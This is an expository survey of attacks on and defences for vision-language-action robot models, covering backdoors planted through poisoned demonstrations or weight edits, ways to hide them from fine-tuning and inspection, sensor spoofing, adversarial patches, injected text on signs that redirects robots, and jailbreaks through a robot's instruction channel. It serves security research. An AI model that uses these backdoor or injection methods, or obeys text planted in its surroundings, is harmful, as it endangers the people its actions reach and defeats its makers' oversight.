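An attacker who can only supply demonstrations relies on ordinary training to tie the trigger to the harmful movement. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed this with GoBA in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. Human operators recorded extra demonstrations on a simulated arm, with a box bearing a toxic warning label on the table. The instruction named another object, such as a tin of soup, but the operators made the arm pick up the box and put it down on the right-hand side. After training on both the normal and the extra demonstrations, the models performed their usual tasks when the box was absent and usually reached for the box when it was present.

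A few poisoned demonstrations can be enough to implant a backdoor. Each task in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, comes with 50 honest demonstrations. When Zhou, Xiao and colleagues added one poisoned demonstration per task, about 2% of the total, the arm completed the attacker's goal in 66.5% of runs with the trigger in view. When they added one to only half the tasks, the backdoor worked only on those tasks, and the overall rate fell to 22.9%. If the hospital robot's maker fine-tuned it on 50 recordings of fetching a blood sample, a dishonest operator might need to add only one poisoned recording to implant a backdoor.

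The harmful movement has to be consistent, or the model's ordinary performance suffers. *BadVLA* (2025), a study of attackers who control training, paired the trigger with random actions in one comparison. The resulting model failed every ordinary task, so any acceptance test would have exposed it. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect with SmolVLA. Ordinary success was 69–79% with random failure movements, compared with 90–92% when the poisoned demonstrations all failed in a similar way. Consistency helps the model learn the fault, but it also leaves a pattern in the data that a defender can look for.

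An attacker who controls training, such as a company that trains models for others, can make a robot fail without teaching it a wrong movement. *BadVLA* does this by changing the part of the model that processes images. Training pushes the internal summary of a scene with the trigger away from the summary of the same scene without it, until their similarity falls from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. The rest of the model then learns only from ordinary scenes, so it has no sensible response to the altered summary. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course as its errors compound and misses its target.

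*FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attack that implants a fault without any training. An attacker with full access to a finished model flips a limited number of the bits that store its weights, so that the robot fails when a chosen object appears. Inspecting the training recordings would not reveal the fault, because none of them are poisoned.

### What the attacks achieved

In State Backdoor, the trigger is a slightly unusual starting pose of the robot's arm. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician setting the pose while servicing the robot. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that runs many attacks on the same models, and adds a new attack, BackdoorVLA. Its trigger combines an object with a phrase in the instruction, and it makes the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements that the attacker chose. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues,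 2026) describes INFUSE, in which the attacker tampers with a base model before its release and has no influence on it afterwards.

| Attack | Models | What the attacker controls | Share of data poisoned | Success on ordinary tasks | Attack success | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA | Training | Attacker's choice | 93–100%; 70% | 92–100%; 88–100% | No |
| GoBA | OpenVLA, π₀ | Dataset, object in view | 10% | 80%; 95% | 58%; 97% | No |
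| State Backdoor | ACT, DP, SmolVLA, π₀, OpenVLA | Dataset, starting pose | 10% | 79–97% | 90–98% | SO-101 arm |
| BackdoorVLA | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA, π₀-fast | Dataset, object in view, phrase | 4% | Reported as preserved | 75%; 52%; 48% | Franka arm, 50% with π₀-fast |
| INFUSE | OpenVLA, π₀.₅, SpatialVLA | Base model before release, object in view | Attacker's choice | 92–98% with OpenVLA | 95%; 86%; 92% after clean fine-tuning | Franka arm, 80% with OpenVLA |

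If a cell has several figures, they are in the same order as the models. The State Backdoor figures come from the real arm, and the main figures for the other attacks come from simulation.

The attack success column mixes different measures. For GoBA and BackdoorVLA, it counts runs in which the robot did what the attacker wanted. For State Backdoor, it counts runs in which the robot failed its task with the trigger present. *BadVLA* and Zhou, Wei and colleagues compare the tampered model with a clean one:

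attack success = (1 − tampered success with trigger ÷ clean success with trigger) × (tampered success without trigger ÷ clean success without trigger)

with a ceiling of 100%. The second factor lowers the score of an attack that damages ordinary performance. In one test of INFUSE on the real arm, the robot had to knock over an object while a blue mug served as the trigger. The clean model succeeded in 46% of runs without the mug and 45% with it, and the tampered model in 44% and 8%. The formula gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%.

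Even without the trigger, the robot in that example usually failed. Across the three tasks on the real arm, the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time and the tampered one 28.3%. The trigger made the tampered model fail nearly every time. This is decent evidence that the backdoor works outside a simulator, but weak evidence about what it would do to a robot good enough to use in a hospital.

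Counting failures alone can also mislead. In simulation, Guo and colleagues report 45.7% attack success for the ACT model on LIBERO's long tasks, but the same tampered model failed 51.7% of them without the trigger, so the attack figure is almost no evidence about the backdoor's effect. Their results on the real arm are much more convincing, since the models succeeded in most ordinary runs and failed in about nine out of ten when the arm started in the trigger pose.

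Making a robot fail is easier than controlling it. In the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, BadVLA caused at least 98% of tasks to fail on average in all three models. BackdoorVLA achieved the attacker's goal every time on one set of OpenVLA tasks but only 19.2% of the time on the long ones. In a single experiment, GoBA stopped OpenVLA from completing its task in nearly every run, but the arm put the box where the attacker wanted it in only 58.4%. In most of the remaining runs, the arm touched or grasped the box but got no further. Even these incomplete attacks could injure someone if the object were a scalpel.

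The benchmark also gives some support to treating implanted faults as their own class. One attack that only changes the camera image stopped OpenVLA in every run, SpatialVLA in 55% of runs and π₀-fast in 25%. The effect of BadVLA, which trains a backdoor into each model, hardly varied between models. This makes sense because a backdoor attack does not depend on an existing weakness in the model.

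Other researchers have had mixed results with the same attacks. Guo and colleagues found that BadVLA, which had almost always worked in simulation, caused failure in 54–76% of runs on their real arm. They blame changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which make a visible trigger less reliable. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tried four earlier attacks on SmolVLA with two datasets of arm recordings:

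| Attack | Data poisoned | Attack success, sorting cubes | Attack success, pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| TabVLA | 2% | 38% | 73% |
| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% | 0% |

TabVLA's 73% is less impressive than it looks, because the model also gave the wrong response to 44% of the pick-and-place frames that had no trigger. The two weakest attacks also had a tenth as much poisoned data as the others. Syeda and Elmahallawy scored 100 recorded frames for each attack rather than letting a robot finish its tasks. Their results give good reason not to assume that a published success rate will hold for a new model, but they don't show that the attacks fail in general.

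### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

If fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint also overwrote any backdoor in it, the robot's maker would get a free defence.

*BadVLA* reports that fine-tuning does not remove its backdoor. After a model with a backdoor for one set of LIBERO tasks was fine-tuned on another set, attack success was still 71–100%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested the same attack and found much lower success after fine-tuning on clean data, averaging 31.7% with OpenVLA and 45.2% with π₀.₅.

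Zhou, Wei and colleagues argue that BadVLA depends on an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning. The disagreement may come from which parts of the model were fine-tuned. BadVLA's own method freezes the vision part of the model while the rest learns its ordinary tasks. If the later fine-tuning also left that part frozen, it could not have overwritten the fault, which would explain the high figures. This is a guess, and a maker should not rely on either result without testing its own procedure.

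INFUSE exploits the fact that fine-tuning changes some parts of a model much more than others. In OpenVLA, fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that process joint readings and produce actions. Zhou, Wei and colleagues put the same kind of backdoor in different parts of the model, then fine-tuned each version on clean data. The attack success rate was 10.8% when the backdoor was in the parts that change most, 42.2% when it was spread through the whole model, and 95.3% when it was in the parts that change least.

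So fine-tuning can remove a backdoor by accident, but a capable attacker can put it in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. The maker could retrain the whole model more aggressively, although this would need more data and might destroy some of the general ability that made the checkpoint worth downloading. Zhou, Wei and colleagues suggest auditing models before release and looking for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. That alone would be weak evidence of a backdoor, since those parts barely change in a clean model either.

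### Searching the data, the weights and the behaviour

Instead of hoping to overwrite a fault, the maker can look for it.

With access to the training data, it can start with the demonstrations. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues tried a cheap filter that looks only at where the arm ends up. They made three kinds of poisoned demonstration. In two of them the arm put an object in the wrong place, and a standard clustering method separated every poisoned demonstration from every honest one. In the third, the arm picked up the wrong object but dropped it in the usual basket, and clustering caught none. A strict distance limit caught 60% of that kind but also threw out 43% of the honest demonstrations. (These two rates assume that the published table has its false positive and false negative columns the wrong way round, since only then do they agree with its accuracy figures.)

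The filter did well on data where every honest run of a task ended in nearly the same spot, but a pooled dataset with thousands of tasks and many kinds of robot has no such spot. A wrong movement is also hard to define. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues note that many different paths can complete the same task, so a robot dataset contains no single correct movement to compare with a suspicious one.

A maker that has only the checkpoint must examine the weights, and the results so far are poor. Guo and colleagues pruned up to 10% of their models' neurons, but attack success stayed above 90% while ordinary performance got worse. Zhou, Wei and colleagues reset up to 20% of the modules in a model carrying the INFUSE backdoor, which lowered attack success only from 95.3% to 90.4%. In both tests, the attack's own designers tried a fairly general defence against it. Defences built for VLAs might do better,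 though there are proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected.

Unlearning, or training a model to drop a particular behaviour, is more selective than pruning. *VLA-Forget* (2026) applies it to unwanted responses in VLAs, such as moving towards a person after a sensitive instruction. Changing only the vision part weakened the response to what the camera saw, but the arm still moved partly towards its target. Changing only the language part also left some of the behaviour. The method worked more cleanly when it updated the vision part, the language and action part, and the layer that connects them. This fits other evidence that a VLA does not store an unwanted behaviour in one place. But an engineer has to know which behaviour to remove, so unlearning can only repair faults that someone has already found.

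The remaining option is to watch what the robot does. Syeda and Elmahallawy ran three detectors on the four attacks they reproduced. STRIP, a method from image classification that disturbs an input and measures how much the output varies, flagged BadVLA on one dataset and missed State Backdoor and TabVLA on both. They did not run STRIP on SilentDrift. A repetition test, which runs the same input twice to see whether the bad action recurs, flagged State Backdoor and BadVLA on both datasets. A test for shifts in the distribution of joint commands flagged all four attacks on both datasets.

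The repetition test replays an input that already contains the trigger, so the defender must have such an input to begin with. Any behavioural test needs something that sets off the backdoor, and a maker that doesn't know the trigger has no input that will do so.

Testing for an implanted fault is easy when the trigger is known. Guo and colleagues turned their attack into a watermark that lets a dataset's owner check whether someone else's model was trained on it. The owner sets the robot's arm to several candidate poses and sees which one produces the planted response. On average, the trigger pose ranked first 97.3% of the time.

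Suppose instead that the hospital robot's maker tries to find an unknown trigger by brute force. It puts 1,000 everyday objects into simulated scenes for 50 tasks and runs each combination ten times. At 30 seconds a run, that takes about 4,200 hours of simulation, which is feasible with enough machines. (These figures are invented.) But the search could still miss the backdoor if it used the right object in the wrong size. In tests with a packet of biscuits as the trigger, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues found that a model trained with one size of packet generally did not respond to other sizes. The search would also miss a trigger in the arm's starting pose or in the wording of an instruction.

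The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot works, shows three attacks on the same simulated task. Under BadVLA the arm wanders away from the objects, under DropVLA the gripper opens at the wrong moment, and under GoBA the arm smoothly picks up and carries the wrong item. A detector that looks for jerky or aimless movement could catch BadVLA but miss GoBA, because GoBA's movements look wrong only when compared with the instruction.

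FlipVLA raises a problem of timing, because someone can change a robot's weights after they have been inspected. The maker could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights after inspection, and the robot could check the weights against it each time it loads them. This would expose a later change to the stored file, but not a change made before the inspection or one made in the robot's working memory after loading. A fault introduced in working memory is endogenous to the robot's next task, but no factory inspection could have found it.

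### Poisoned predictions

The attacks above put the backdoor in a policy. In a robot that plans with a world model, the backdoor could be in the learned dynamics instead. There is less direct evidence for this kind of backdoor, and Liu, Chen and colleagues had to piece together its five phases from separate studies. The account below is inferred from how world models learn.

In simplified form, training reduces the gap between what the model W predicts and what happened next:

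loss = average of ‖W(s, a) − s′‖²

where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the state that followed. An attacker could add records in which a yellow tag is visible and s′ shows an empty corridor, although a person was standing there. The model would learn to leave people out of its predictions when it sees the tag.

An attacker does not have to alter the planner. Suppose the planner gives a short route past a nurse a penalty of 2 for distance and 10 for the predicted collision, and gives a longer route a penalty of 5. It chooses the longer route. When the tag is in view, the model no longer predicts the collision, so the short route's penalty falls to 2 and the planner chooses that route instead.

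An average test score would hide this. If the tag appears in 10 of 10,000 test records and the prediction error on those ten is 50 times the usual size, the average error rises by only about 5%.

In one respect, though, poisoned dynamics should be easier to find than poisoned demonstrations. Engineers can check a prediction against what happened next, whereas a demonstration records a choice that may have no single right answer. They could run recorded actions through a physics simulator and investigate the records that don't match its results. They could also compare the robot's predictions with what its cameras later record, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

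The simulator would catch invented outcomes better than staged ones. If an attacker recorded every braking test on a freshly waxed floor, the data would be genuine, but the world model would still learn the wrong stopping distance for an ordinary ward. Comparing predictions with later images reveals the error only after the trigger has appeared and the robot has started to move.

### Erasing the trigger while the robot works

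A maker that cannot find the backdoor may still be able to keep the trigger from reaching the model. Crude ways of cleaning the camera image, such as compressing it or adding noise, do not work. BadVLA's attack success averaged 97.7% under heavy compression and 94.1% with the strongest noise tested. INFUSE reached 87.5% under heavy compression and 91.5% with noise. These backdoors apparently respond to a recognisable object rather than to fine detail that compression would destroy.

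Newer defences find the trigger by its effect on the model's attention. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) studied image question-answering models rather than robots, and found that the parts of an image containing a trigger draw attention away from the text. Its defence looks for an abnormal balance between attention to the image and attention to the text, and removes the suspicious parts of the image before the model answers. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues saw a similar shift in OpenVLA. When the biscuits were on the table, the backdoored model attended to them instead of the soup in its instruction, and the original model did not.

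*When Attention Betrays* (2026) applies this idea to robots in a system called Bera. It works in three steps:

1. Bera examines attention in the deeper layers of the model for an abnormal pattern.
2. It identifies the parts of the image responsible.
3. A separate decoder rebuilds the image without the trigger, and the robot acts on the rebuilt image.

The maker does not have to retrain anything to use Bera. The researchers report that it worked on two humanoid robots, a desktop arm, and an industrial UR5 arm without adjustment for each one.

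*TrustVLA* (2026) addresses a situation close to that of a hospital robot's maker. The user has a finished checkpoint, can read its internal activity and record some clean runs, but has no poisoned data and does not know what the trigger looks like. The defence is for triggers that occupy a compact part of the image, such as a patch or an object. It does not promise recovery when the trigger is a tint over the whole image or is inseparable from an object the task requires, or when the attacker adapts to the defence. In those cases, the aim is to detect the attack cautiously and fail safely.

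Bera and TrustVLA protect a robot from an implanted fault by changing what it sees during operation. At first sight, this makes it awkward to organise defences by origin, because one would expect a fault in the weights to be fixed there, and input cleaning to be a defence against exogenous threats. A maker that had assigned backdoors entirely to its pre-deployment team might never have considered either system.

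The objection succeeds against that division of labour, but origin still matters. A blue mug can be identified as a trigger because the model has an exaggerated response to it, and that response comes from the tampered weights. The designers of these defences had to know what kind of fault they were looking for, even though they chose to block it at the camera.

Image defences leave the model's weights unchanged, so the maker would have to run one on every robot for as long as the checkpoint remained in use, and each check would take time from the control loop. They also cannot erase a trigger that is a starting pose rather than something in the image. Guo and colleagues tested Semantic Shield, an older defence that steers visual attention towards meaningful parts of the scene, and it lowered attack success only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

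A robot that acts on a rebuilt image could drive into a real object, such as a mug or a trolley on a ward, if the defence has removed that object from the image as a suspected trigger. A sensible design would therefore give the original image to the component that avoids collisions, or stop the robot when the suspicious region lies in its path. The descriptions of Bera and TrustVLA above include neither precaution; both are inferred from how such a defence works.

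A runtime alarm can also give the maker an input that triggers the backdoor, which its earlier tests lacked. Engineers could replay the saved images to confirm the fault, see which behaviour to unlearn, and search the training data for other recordings that contain the trigger object. The robots would need to keep the original images, because the cleaned ones no longer show the trigger.

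## Do threats from sensors, scenes and prompts form one class?

A robot maker that divided its security work by origin would give one team every threat that can reach a robot on the ward. This saves effort only if those threats share defences. Consider four attacks on the hospital robot as it collects and delivers a blood sample, all exogenous under the working definition:

- Someone fires false pulses into its laser scanner, which then reports an obstacle in an empty corridor.
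- Someone sticks a printed pattern to the counter, and the model misjudges the position of the robot's own gripper.
- Someone tapes up a notice that all samples now go to the third floor. The robot reads it correctly and obeys.
- Someone picks up the tablet that nurses use to instruct the robot and orders it to park across an emergency exit.

The table shows where each case first goes wrong and which defence addresses it most directly.

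| Attack | Is the signal genuine? | Does the model read it correctly? | May the source give orders? | Most direct defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False laser pulses | No | | | Comparison with other sensors |
| Printed pattern | Yes | No | | Robust training |
| False notice | Yes | Yes | No | Limits on what text in the scene may change |
| Harmful request on the tablet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusal and authorisation |

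Surveys group these cases differently. Under the rule described earlier, Liu, Guo and colleagues assign patches and false signals to the sensors, and misleading notices to the physical scene. Li, Zheng and colleagues also place patches and sensor spoofing under perception, but put jailbreaks under planning. Li, Yin and colleagues group interference with sensors and changes to the surroundings as "physical interventions", because neither needs digital access. This grouping helps a hospital work out who could carry out an attack, but is little help in stopping one. This category also includes SilentDrift, which Liu, Guo and colleagues class as a backdoor.

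### False sensor signals

A laser scanner sends out a pulse of light and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A scanner's pulse returns from a wall 2 metres away after about 13 nanoseconds. If a false pulse arrives after 3.3 nanoseconds, the scanner reports an obstacle half a metre away and the robot stops. The learned model has responded correctly to a false reading. Similarly, a false satellite signal can shift a drone's estimated position, so that the drone follows a sensible route from the wrong starting point.

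In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the cameras and microphones of robots controlled by VLAs. They modelled the effects of eight known kinds of interference, which use lasers, projected light, sound or electromagnetic signals. They applied these effects to four VLAs in simulation, then attacked a real Franka arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table gives successful runs out of ten on the real arm for some of the attacks.

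| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | π₀-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser blinds the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projector adds a false image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Interference adds coloured strips | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Noise drowns out the spoken instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Attacker adds a spoken command | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The camera attacks stopped nearly every model. The evidence is weakest for OpenVLA, which failed half its runs without any attack. Ten runs are also too few to draw conclusions from small differences.

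Simulation predicted some of these results poorly. Under the strongest simulated light projection, π₀ completed 77–98% of its tasks, depending on the set, but on the real arm it succeeded only once in ten runs. Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned, which is hard to accept for this attack. The real arm had a different task and only an hour of training data, which may explain part of the gap.

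How much an attacker needs to know is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model or the type of sensor. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to interfere with sensors, suggests that this assumption is optimistic for sound attacks, which require knowing the particular sensor's resonant frequency. Lasers have worked from more than ten metres away, but holding a beam on a sensor at that range often requires a fixed installation, and would presumably be harder if the robot kept moving.

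The direct defence is to compare measurements that should agree, as with the distance readings in the earlier example. Suppose the robot's positioning system reports a movement of ten metres in one second, but its wheels have turned only far enough for half a metre. The robot can slow down and use its laser scans to work out where it is, regardless of how the attacker produced the false position. The comparison needs some tolerance for ordinary errors such as a slipping wheel.

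Training can also help. Lu and colleagues retrained the models with attacked images in 30% of the data. Under medium-strength blurring, OpenVLA's average success rose from almost zero to 44%, while its success without an attack fell by about three percentage points. Under medium light projection, it rose only from 42% to 45%. Training can help a model cope with a distorted picture, but it cannot restore information that a blinded camera failed to record.

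### Patterns that a model misreads

With a patch, the camera works properly and records the sticker accurately. The error comes from the model.

A VLA that relies on camera images has to find the robot's arm in them before it can plan a movement. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a patch that disrupts this step by making the model less able to recognise the real arm and more likely to mistake the patch for an arm. Suppose the blood tube is 10 centimetres to the right of the gripper, but the model mistakes a patch 30 centimetres to the right for the gripper. The gripper should move 10 centimetres right, but the model commands it to move 20 centimetres left.

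Fu and colleagues made their patch with full access to one version of OpenVLA. The patch covered 5% of the camera image. In simulation, the model failed all 500 runs with the patch in view and 16% of runs without it.

Some of the harm from a patch comes from an unexpected object being in view. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports that a random pattern raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 23.2% to 49.5%, and an optimised patch raised it to 100%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, the random pattern raised failures from 3.2% to 19.7%. If a study gives only the 100% figure, readers will attribute to the attacker's design some failures that an ordinary poster might cause. The same researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA to keep its attention stable, which cut its failure rate under attack from 100% to 25.9% in simulation. Across 2,000 real-world trials, average success under severe patch attacks rose from 23.0%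 to 67.4%.

An attacker can also make a robot do nothing. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used full access to a model's weights to find faint changes to the camera image that make the model output a "stop" or "do nothing" signal. Each pixel could change by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255. The attack alternates between finding wordings of the instruction that keep the robot moving and adjusting the image until it stops the robot despite those wordings. The resulting image should work whatever instruction the robot receives.

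On simulated tasks, the attack froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of tests, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π₀ in 59.8%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% and never froze the other two. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that freezing tends to prolong itself because the camera's view stays the same while the robot is frozen. An attack that makes the arm move also changes that view, which can make the attack fail.

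FreezeVLA makes small, controlled changes across a whole image. A printed sheet could not do this, so the attacker would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model. A secure connection from the camera would prevent that without making the model any more robust. VLA-Hijack and FreezeVLA both exploit a model's misreading of an image, but a hospital could block FreezeVLA with ordinary network security and would still be open to VLA-Hijack.

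### Using joint sensors to expose a patch

A comparison between sensors, the natural defence against false signals, can also catch some patches. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compare where the model sees the arm with where the arm must be. The sensors in the joints give the arm's true pose. From that pose and the camera's known position, a program calculates which parts of the image the arm should occupy. It then examines the model's internal summary of each part of the image for features that normally represent the arm, and combines the result into one number:

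D = √(sum over image regions of w × d²)

Here w is a region's share of the arm-like evidence and d is its distance from the nearest place where the arm should appear. If all the evidence lies on the real arm, D is zero. If a patch 40 pixels away accounts for 10% of the evidence, D is √(0.1 × 40²), or about 13 pixels. When D passes a threshold, the defence hides the regions that contribute most to the mismatch, and the model acts on the rest of the image.

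Wang, Xu and Li tested a patch and a defence against it on a real robot arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without the patch, 5 of 20 with it, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence. In simulation, seven patches cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%. The defence raised it to 42–75%, compared with 53–78% without an attack.

They also tested an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. A patch that kept D low enough to avoid detection did little more harm than random noise. This is encouraging, although the test covered only one attack on one set of tasks. The defence would not detect a patch that made the model confuse one patient's tube with another's, because the arm would still appear in the right place. The defence also depends on the joint readings being genuine.

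### Signs that a robot should not obey

With the notice about the third floor, the robot's mistake was to treat correctly read words as an order.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, demonstrated this with a small robotic car that had another vehicle parked in front of it. A vision-language model looked at images from the car's camera and decided whether to drive on. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a printed sign fixed to the parked vehicle, and 93% with the sign placed to one side. For InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, the corresponding rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These are rates of commands the models gave in response to photographs, not of collisions. Both models are now several generations old.

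GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a crash, then gave the sign as a reason to go ahead. CHAI depends mainly on the model's ability to read, since a sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In a simulated task where a drone had to choose a roof to land on, well-chosen words in plain black and white redirected GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases. Optimised colours raised this to 72.8%, but the same kind of optimisation with poorly chosen words achieved only 6.3%. When a drone had to find a police car, plain lettering with the right words worked 86.5% of the time.

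*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on 3,957 combinations of tasks and simulated scenes. Its system, SHAWSHANK, writes short malicious instructions and suggests a surface to put them on, such as a wall. The attacker cannot speak to the robot, send it text or see inside the model. The attack succeeded in 75% of tests with Qwen3-VL and 59% with GPT-4o. Existing defences helped only partly. The attack still succeeded 52% of the time against Qwen3Guard and 65% against SAP.

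Liu, Guo and colleagues explain that a filter for malicious text is the wrong tool here, because even a harmless sentence may be one that should not be able to change the robot's task. The notice about the third floor contains nothing that a filter should flag. The robot needs to track where each piece of text came from and what that source is allowed to change. For example, a hospital might let notices slow the robot down or reroute it, but accept a new destination only from its ordering system, though this rule has not been tested as a defence. Under such a rule, a false warning about a wet floor could delay a blood sample, but no notice could send it to the wrong floor.

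Burbano and colleagues doubt that such authentication can work in open places, because it assumes a fixed set of trusted people. A self-driving car may have to follow a road worker's sign, which it would miss if it ignored all text. They think a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate given its state, surroundings and mission. That is much harder for the model than checking a list of permissions. Restricting which instructions a robot may take from signs is easier in a hospital than on a street, because a hospital knows its staff and can decide in advance which posted instructions its robots should follow.

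### Harmful requests through the user's channel

The nurses' tablet is the proper channel for orders, so an attacker who uses it does not have to falsify a signal or pass off a notice as a command. The attack succeeds if the model accepts a harmful order.

This research grew out of jailbreaks for chatbots. According to Liu, Guo and colleagues, the early study BadRobot drew attention to a mismatch between a model's refusals in conversation and the safety of its actions. RoboPAIR automated the search for prompts that make simulated or real robots behave dangerously. POEX later required that the harmful plan be one the robot's skills could carry out. BadNAVer and PINA extended these attacks to robots that navigate by language.

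A robot may be unable to carry out a harmful request that its model has agreed to. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that studies that count only the model's agreement systematically exaggerate the danger to robots.

Both defences and attacks have improved since those first studies. RoboGuard, the plan check described earlier, stopped nearly all of RoboPAIR's attacks. Li, Kang and colleagues report that SHAWSHANK succeeded in about 75% of their tests, compared with 30% for a version of BadRobot. The setting may explain part of that gap, because BadRobot relies on long prompts, which are better suited to conversation than to text on a wall.

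Refusal and authorisation stop different people. If a visitor uses the tablet to send a sample to the wrong floor, a model trained to refuse harmful orders will comply because the request sounds harmless, but a login would stop the visitor. If a nurse with a valid login tells the robot to block the emergency exit, the robot has to refuse.

### How far each defence carries over

False signals and patches share some defences. Robust training helped against both, and using several sensors together exposed patches. Liu, Guo and colleagues have good reason to group the two attacks, because both distort perception.

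The connection with instructions is much weaker. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues exposed VLAs to 17 kinds of disturbance in their observations, surroundings, instructions and actions. Earlier methods that made models robust to visual disturbances did not make them more robust to the other kinds. The study covers real-world disturbances in general, not only attacks, but it is the most direct evidence that protecting a robot against disturbances in one type of input does not protect it against disturbances in the others.

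Similar consequences can hide these differences. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) describes an early comparison in which unfamiliar scenes, written prompts and adversarial patches had comparable effects on OpenVLA, making it fail more often and take longer. A hospital that recorded only late and failed deliveries might conclude that they were all one problem and could be fixed the same way.

The spoken command in the *Phantom Menace* experiments is both a sensor threat and a prompt threat. It enters as a false signal in the microphone, but the robot's speech recogniser turns it into text, which reaches the model the same way the user's instructions do. On the real arm it stopped OpenVLA-OFT completely but made π₀ fail only one run in ten. Lu and colleagues attribute the first result to a component that makes OpenVLA-OFT follow instructions more closely, and suggest that π₀ may have memorised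 which actions go with which scene. That would be poor security, since a robot that ignores a false order may also ignore a real one. The memorisation explanation also fits badly with another of their results, in which π₀ failed every run on the real arm when noise drowned out its instruction. Whatever the explanation, the hospital could block the attack by having nurses confirm spoken orders on the tablet, while training on blurred images would not help.

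A defence for one case may make another worse. Li, Kang and colleagues also used text in the scene to make robots reject legitimate tasks, which reduced successful planning by 57% with GPT-4o and 77% with Qwen3-VL. A stricter safety filter would help against a harmful request on the tablet, but it might also make the robot reject legitimate tasks more often when someone puts up an alarming notice.

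An action check can catch a dangerous movement whatever its cause, so it is not a reason to treat exogenous threats as a class. The four cases do share their timing. A maker can tell from this when its defences must operate, but not what they should be.

### Patches that work on other models

An attacker may not need the hospital robot's own weights to design a patch for it. Wang, Xu and Li point out that a patch made with a public checkpoint can work on models that others have fine-tuned from that checkpoint, even for tasks the attacker has never seen. In their simulations, patches designed on one set of tasks cut OpenVLA's success rate on three other sets from 53–73% to at most 10%.

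Research on backdoors suggests one explanation. If fine-tuning barely changes the vision parts of OpenVLA, whatever makes the public model misread a patch will probably survive in models derived from it, much as a carefully placed backdoor does. This is an inference that the patch studies did not test.

Fu and colleagues also tried their patch on models of other designs. They made it with one version of OpenVLA and tested it on eleven other models, each trained for a particular set of tasks. The table shows average failure rates calculated from their results.

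| What was in view | OpenVLA, three other versions | UniVLA, four versions | CronusVLA, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| Random pattern | 34% | 7% | 10% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Strongest earlier patch | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack | over 99% | 74% | 21% |

The earlier patch worked well only on models closely related to the one it was made for. VLA-Hijack also worked on most versions of UniVLA, though one version failed every run and another failed only 25% of runs. The attack was much less effective on CronusVLA. That model processes several successive images, which might help because a sticker does not move like an arm, but this is a guess.

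A patch made from recordings of real robots transferred just as well. It caused an average failure rate of 64% across twelve simulated models, so the attacker did not need images from the simulator.

### The learned weakness behind a patch

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers learn patterns that help predict the right label but that people do not notice. On this account, attacks transfer between classifiers because they manipulate these patterns, which other models trained on similar data have also learned.

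To test this, they made slight changes to images so that a classifier gave them the wrong label. They then trained a new classifier on the changed images and the wrong labels. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the patterns that people had missed must have carried real information.

Fu and colleagues make a related argument about robots, but the feature they describe is visible to people. They argue that every VLA learns to recognise the robot's arm, so a pattern that imitates an arm can fool models with very different designs. As evidence, they note that patches designed only to disturb a robot's actions came to look like arm joints. When they removed the part of their method that hides the real arm from the model, the attack lost almost all its effect.

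In further support, Wang, Xu and Li found that a patch worked little better than random noise when it had to leave the model's internal representation of the arm unchanged. They also found that adding a second, natural-looking robot arm to the camera image reduced OpenVLA's average success rate across four sets of tasks from 68% to 4%, and π₀'s from 92% to 45%.

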